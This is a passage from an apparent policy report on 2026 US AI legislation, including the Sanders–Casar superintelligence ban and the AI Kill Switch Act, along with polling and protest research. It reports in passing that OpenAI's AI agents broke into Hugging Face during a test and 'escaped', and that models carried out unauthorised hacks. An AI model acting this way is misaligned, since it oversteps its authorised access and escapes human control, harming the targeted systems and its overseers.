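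Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee and the House version to the Oversight Committee. Neither has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders intends to revive his, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

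He will have more allies by then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in November. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding Donald Trump's veto would take 67.

### The kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

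No campaign in this series asked for the "AI Kill Switch" bill. "We don't slow down how they build their models," Rep. Ted Lieu said in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). On 8 October, he and the Republican Brett Guthrie both rejected any slowdown in AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. "China's not going to stop," Guthrie said, making for the whole country the argument about competition that developers make for themselves.

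Rep. Ted Lieu doesn't make the campaigners' accusation either. He says that the *models* are carrying out unauthorised hacks, and that "if it goes rogue" someone must be able to turn it off. The Stochastic Parrots researchers would object that this leaves out the people who ran the tests. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece with no named author that Lieu's office reposted, is closer to the campaigners. It says that AI companies must slow their race to build "powerful technology they cannot control", but it is not a statement by Lieu or Moran.

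The bill might not apply to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems a company offers to others, and incidents outside "structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using a model the company had not released.

On 26 November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who has since joined the House Democratic leadership, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. It has better prospects than the ban because it has a Republican sponsor and would require much less of the companies. Not every Republican likes it, however, and Senator John Kennedy wants the companies rather than any government to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*.

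### The administration's refusal

Speaking about superintelligence at the United Nations in September, Trump said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests that he did not know the word's technical meaning, since in the same speech he proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Either way, he was refusing to slow the industry down. His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models.

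The administration has also opposed much milder measures. In February the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The result is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, which may not have been what they cared about, but opposing the White House on the issue evidently did not stop him from winning.

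In June Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let the government examine advanced models before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that he has also announced an AI czar to lead federal policy, and that in September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI bills, citing the escaped agents. The government is paying more attention to AI than it did in 2023, but it has not accepted the demand to stop.

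### What polls can and cannot show

The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The latest figure cited here is from its report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), based on a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
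| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

Concern rose sharply between the surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, a period that includes the pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME essay and the extinction statement. Millions of people also first tried ChatGPT in that period, after OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022. Nobody can separate these causes using one national figure. After 2023 concern barely changed, although the campaigns grew and became much more accusatory. This is evidence against any large effect on general worry, at least before the break-ins.

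People can worry about AI without blaming the companies or wanting a pause, so Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which reports on trust, is more useful than a measure of worry alone. Of 5,410 adults surveyed in August 2024, 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, which is awkward for campaigners who want the government to take over the decision.

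A Gallup poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness, found in 2025 that 80 percent of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This figure does not measure support for a pause, because people who accept slower development might still oppose a deliberate halt. The Future of Life Institute did ask about a pause in the launch poll for its 2025 statement, but it was campaigning for a ban.

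AI had become an election issue by November 2026. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the poll grouped the two together, that majority may include voters who were angry about a data center's effect on their electricity bills but had no opinion on superintelligence. The result also does not show whether voters wanted the companies to stop.

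### Whether blame persuades people

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message better than polls can. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, randomly assigning them headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This weakens one objection to the 2023 letter, that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harms AI is already causing.

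It doesn't show whether people respond better when campaigners blame the companies. To test that, researchers could give two groups the same facts about the Hugging Face attack, but tell one that agents had escaped and the other that OpenAI had restarted its tests without monitoring them. They could then ask both groups whom they blamed and whether they supported a pause. Blaming OpenAI might well reduce support for a pause, because readers may conclude that the company should be more careful, rather than that nobody can control the agents, as they may if they hear only about the escape.

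Research on other movements gives campaigners more reason to blame somebody. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 estimates from earlier studies of why people join protests. People were more likely to act if they felt an injustice, identified with the group, and thought the group could succeed. Accusing a company can make people feel an injustice, but it doesn't make them more confident of success, and saying that no company can stop alone may make them less confident. The findings also cover only who takes part, so they don't show whether the accused gives way.

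Disruptive tactics involve a clearer trade-off. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants were given descriptions of more or less extreme protests. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property, and in five of the six experiments their support for its cause also fell. They tended to see the extreme actions as immoral and to identify less with the protesters. Feinberg and his colleagues call this a dilemma because the same actions can attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

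A radical group can nevertheless help a moderate one. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, ran two experiments on animal rights and climate protest, with 2,772 participants. They kept the moderate group the same and varied the radical group beside it. When the radicals used extreme tactics, people saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

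Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the British public before and after a week of disruptive protests by the climate group Just Stop Oil. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to show more support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. But the researchers could not choose at random who heard about the protests, so something else might explain the link.

If the same thing happens with AI, Stop AI's blockades should have made PauseAI look more reasonable, but the effect may have been small. Most people already knew about climate change and animal rights, while probably few had heard of both AI groups, let alone compared them. Chaining the door of a closed office is also mild compared with the property destruction in some of the experiments, so both the contrast between the groups and the loss of support should be smaller. Blocking an OpenAI office, unlike blocking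 a highway, inconveniences almost no one except the company the protesters accuse.

The contrast also depends on people being able to tell PauseAI and Stop AI apart. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, both groups had to explain that the suspect had posted in their online forums but had never been a member. Someone who first heard of the groups that week probably heard of them together, as the ones whose forums the suspect had used.
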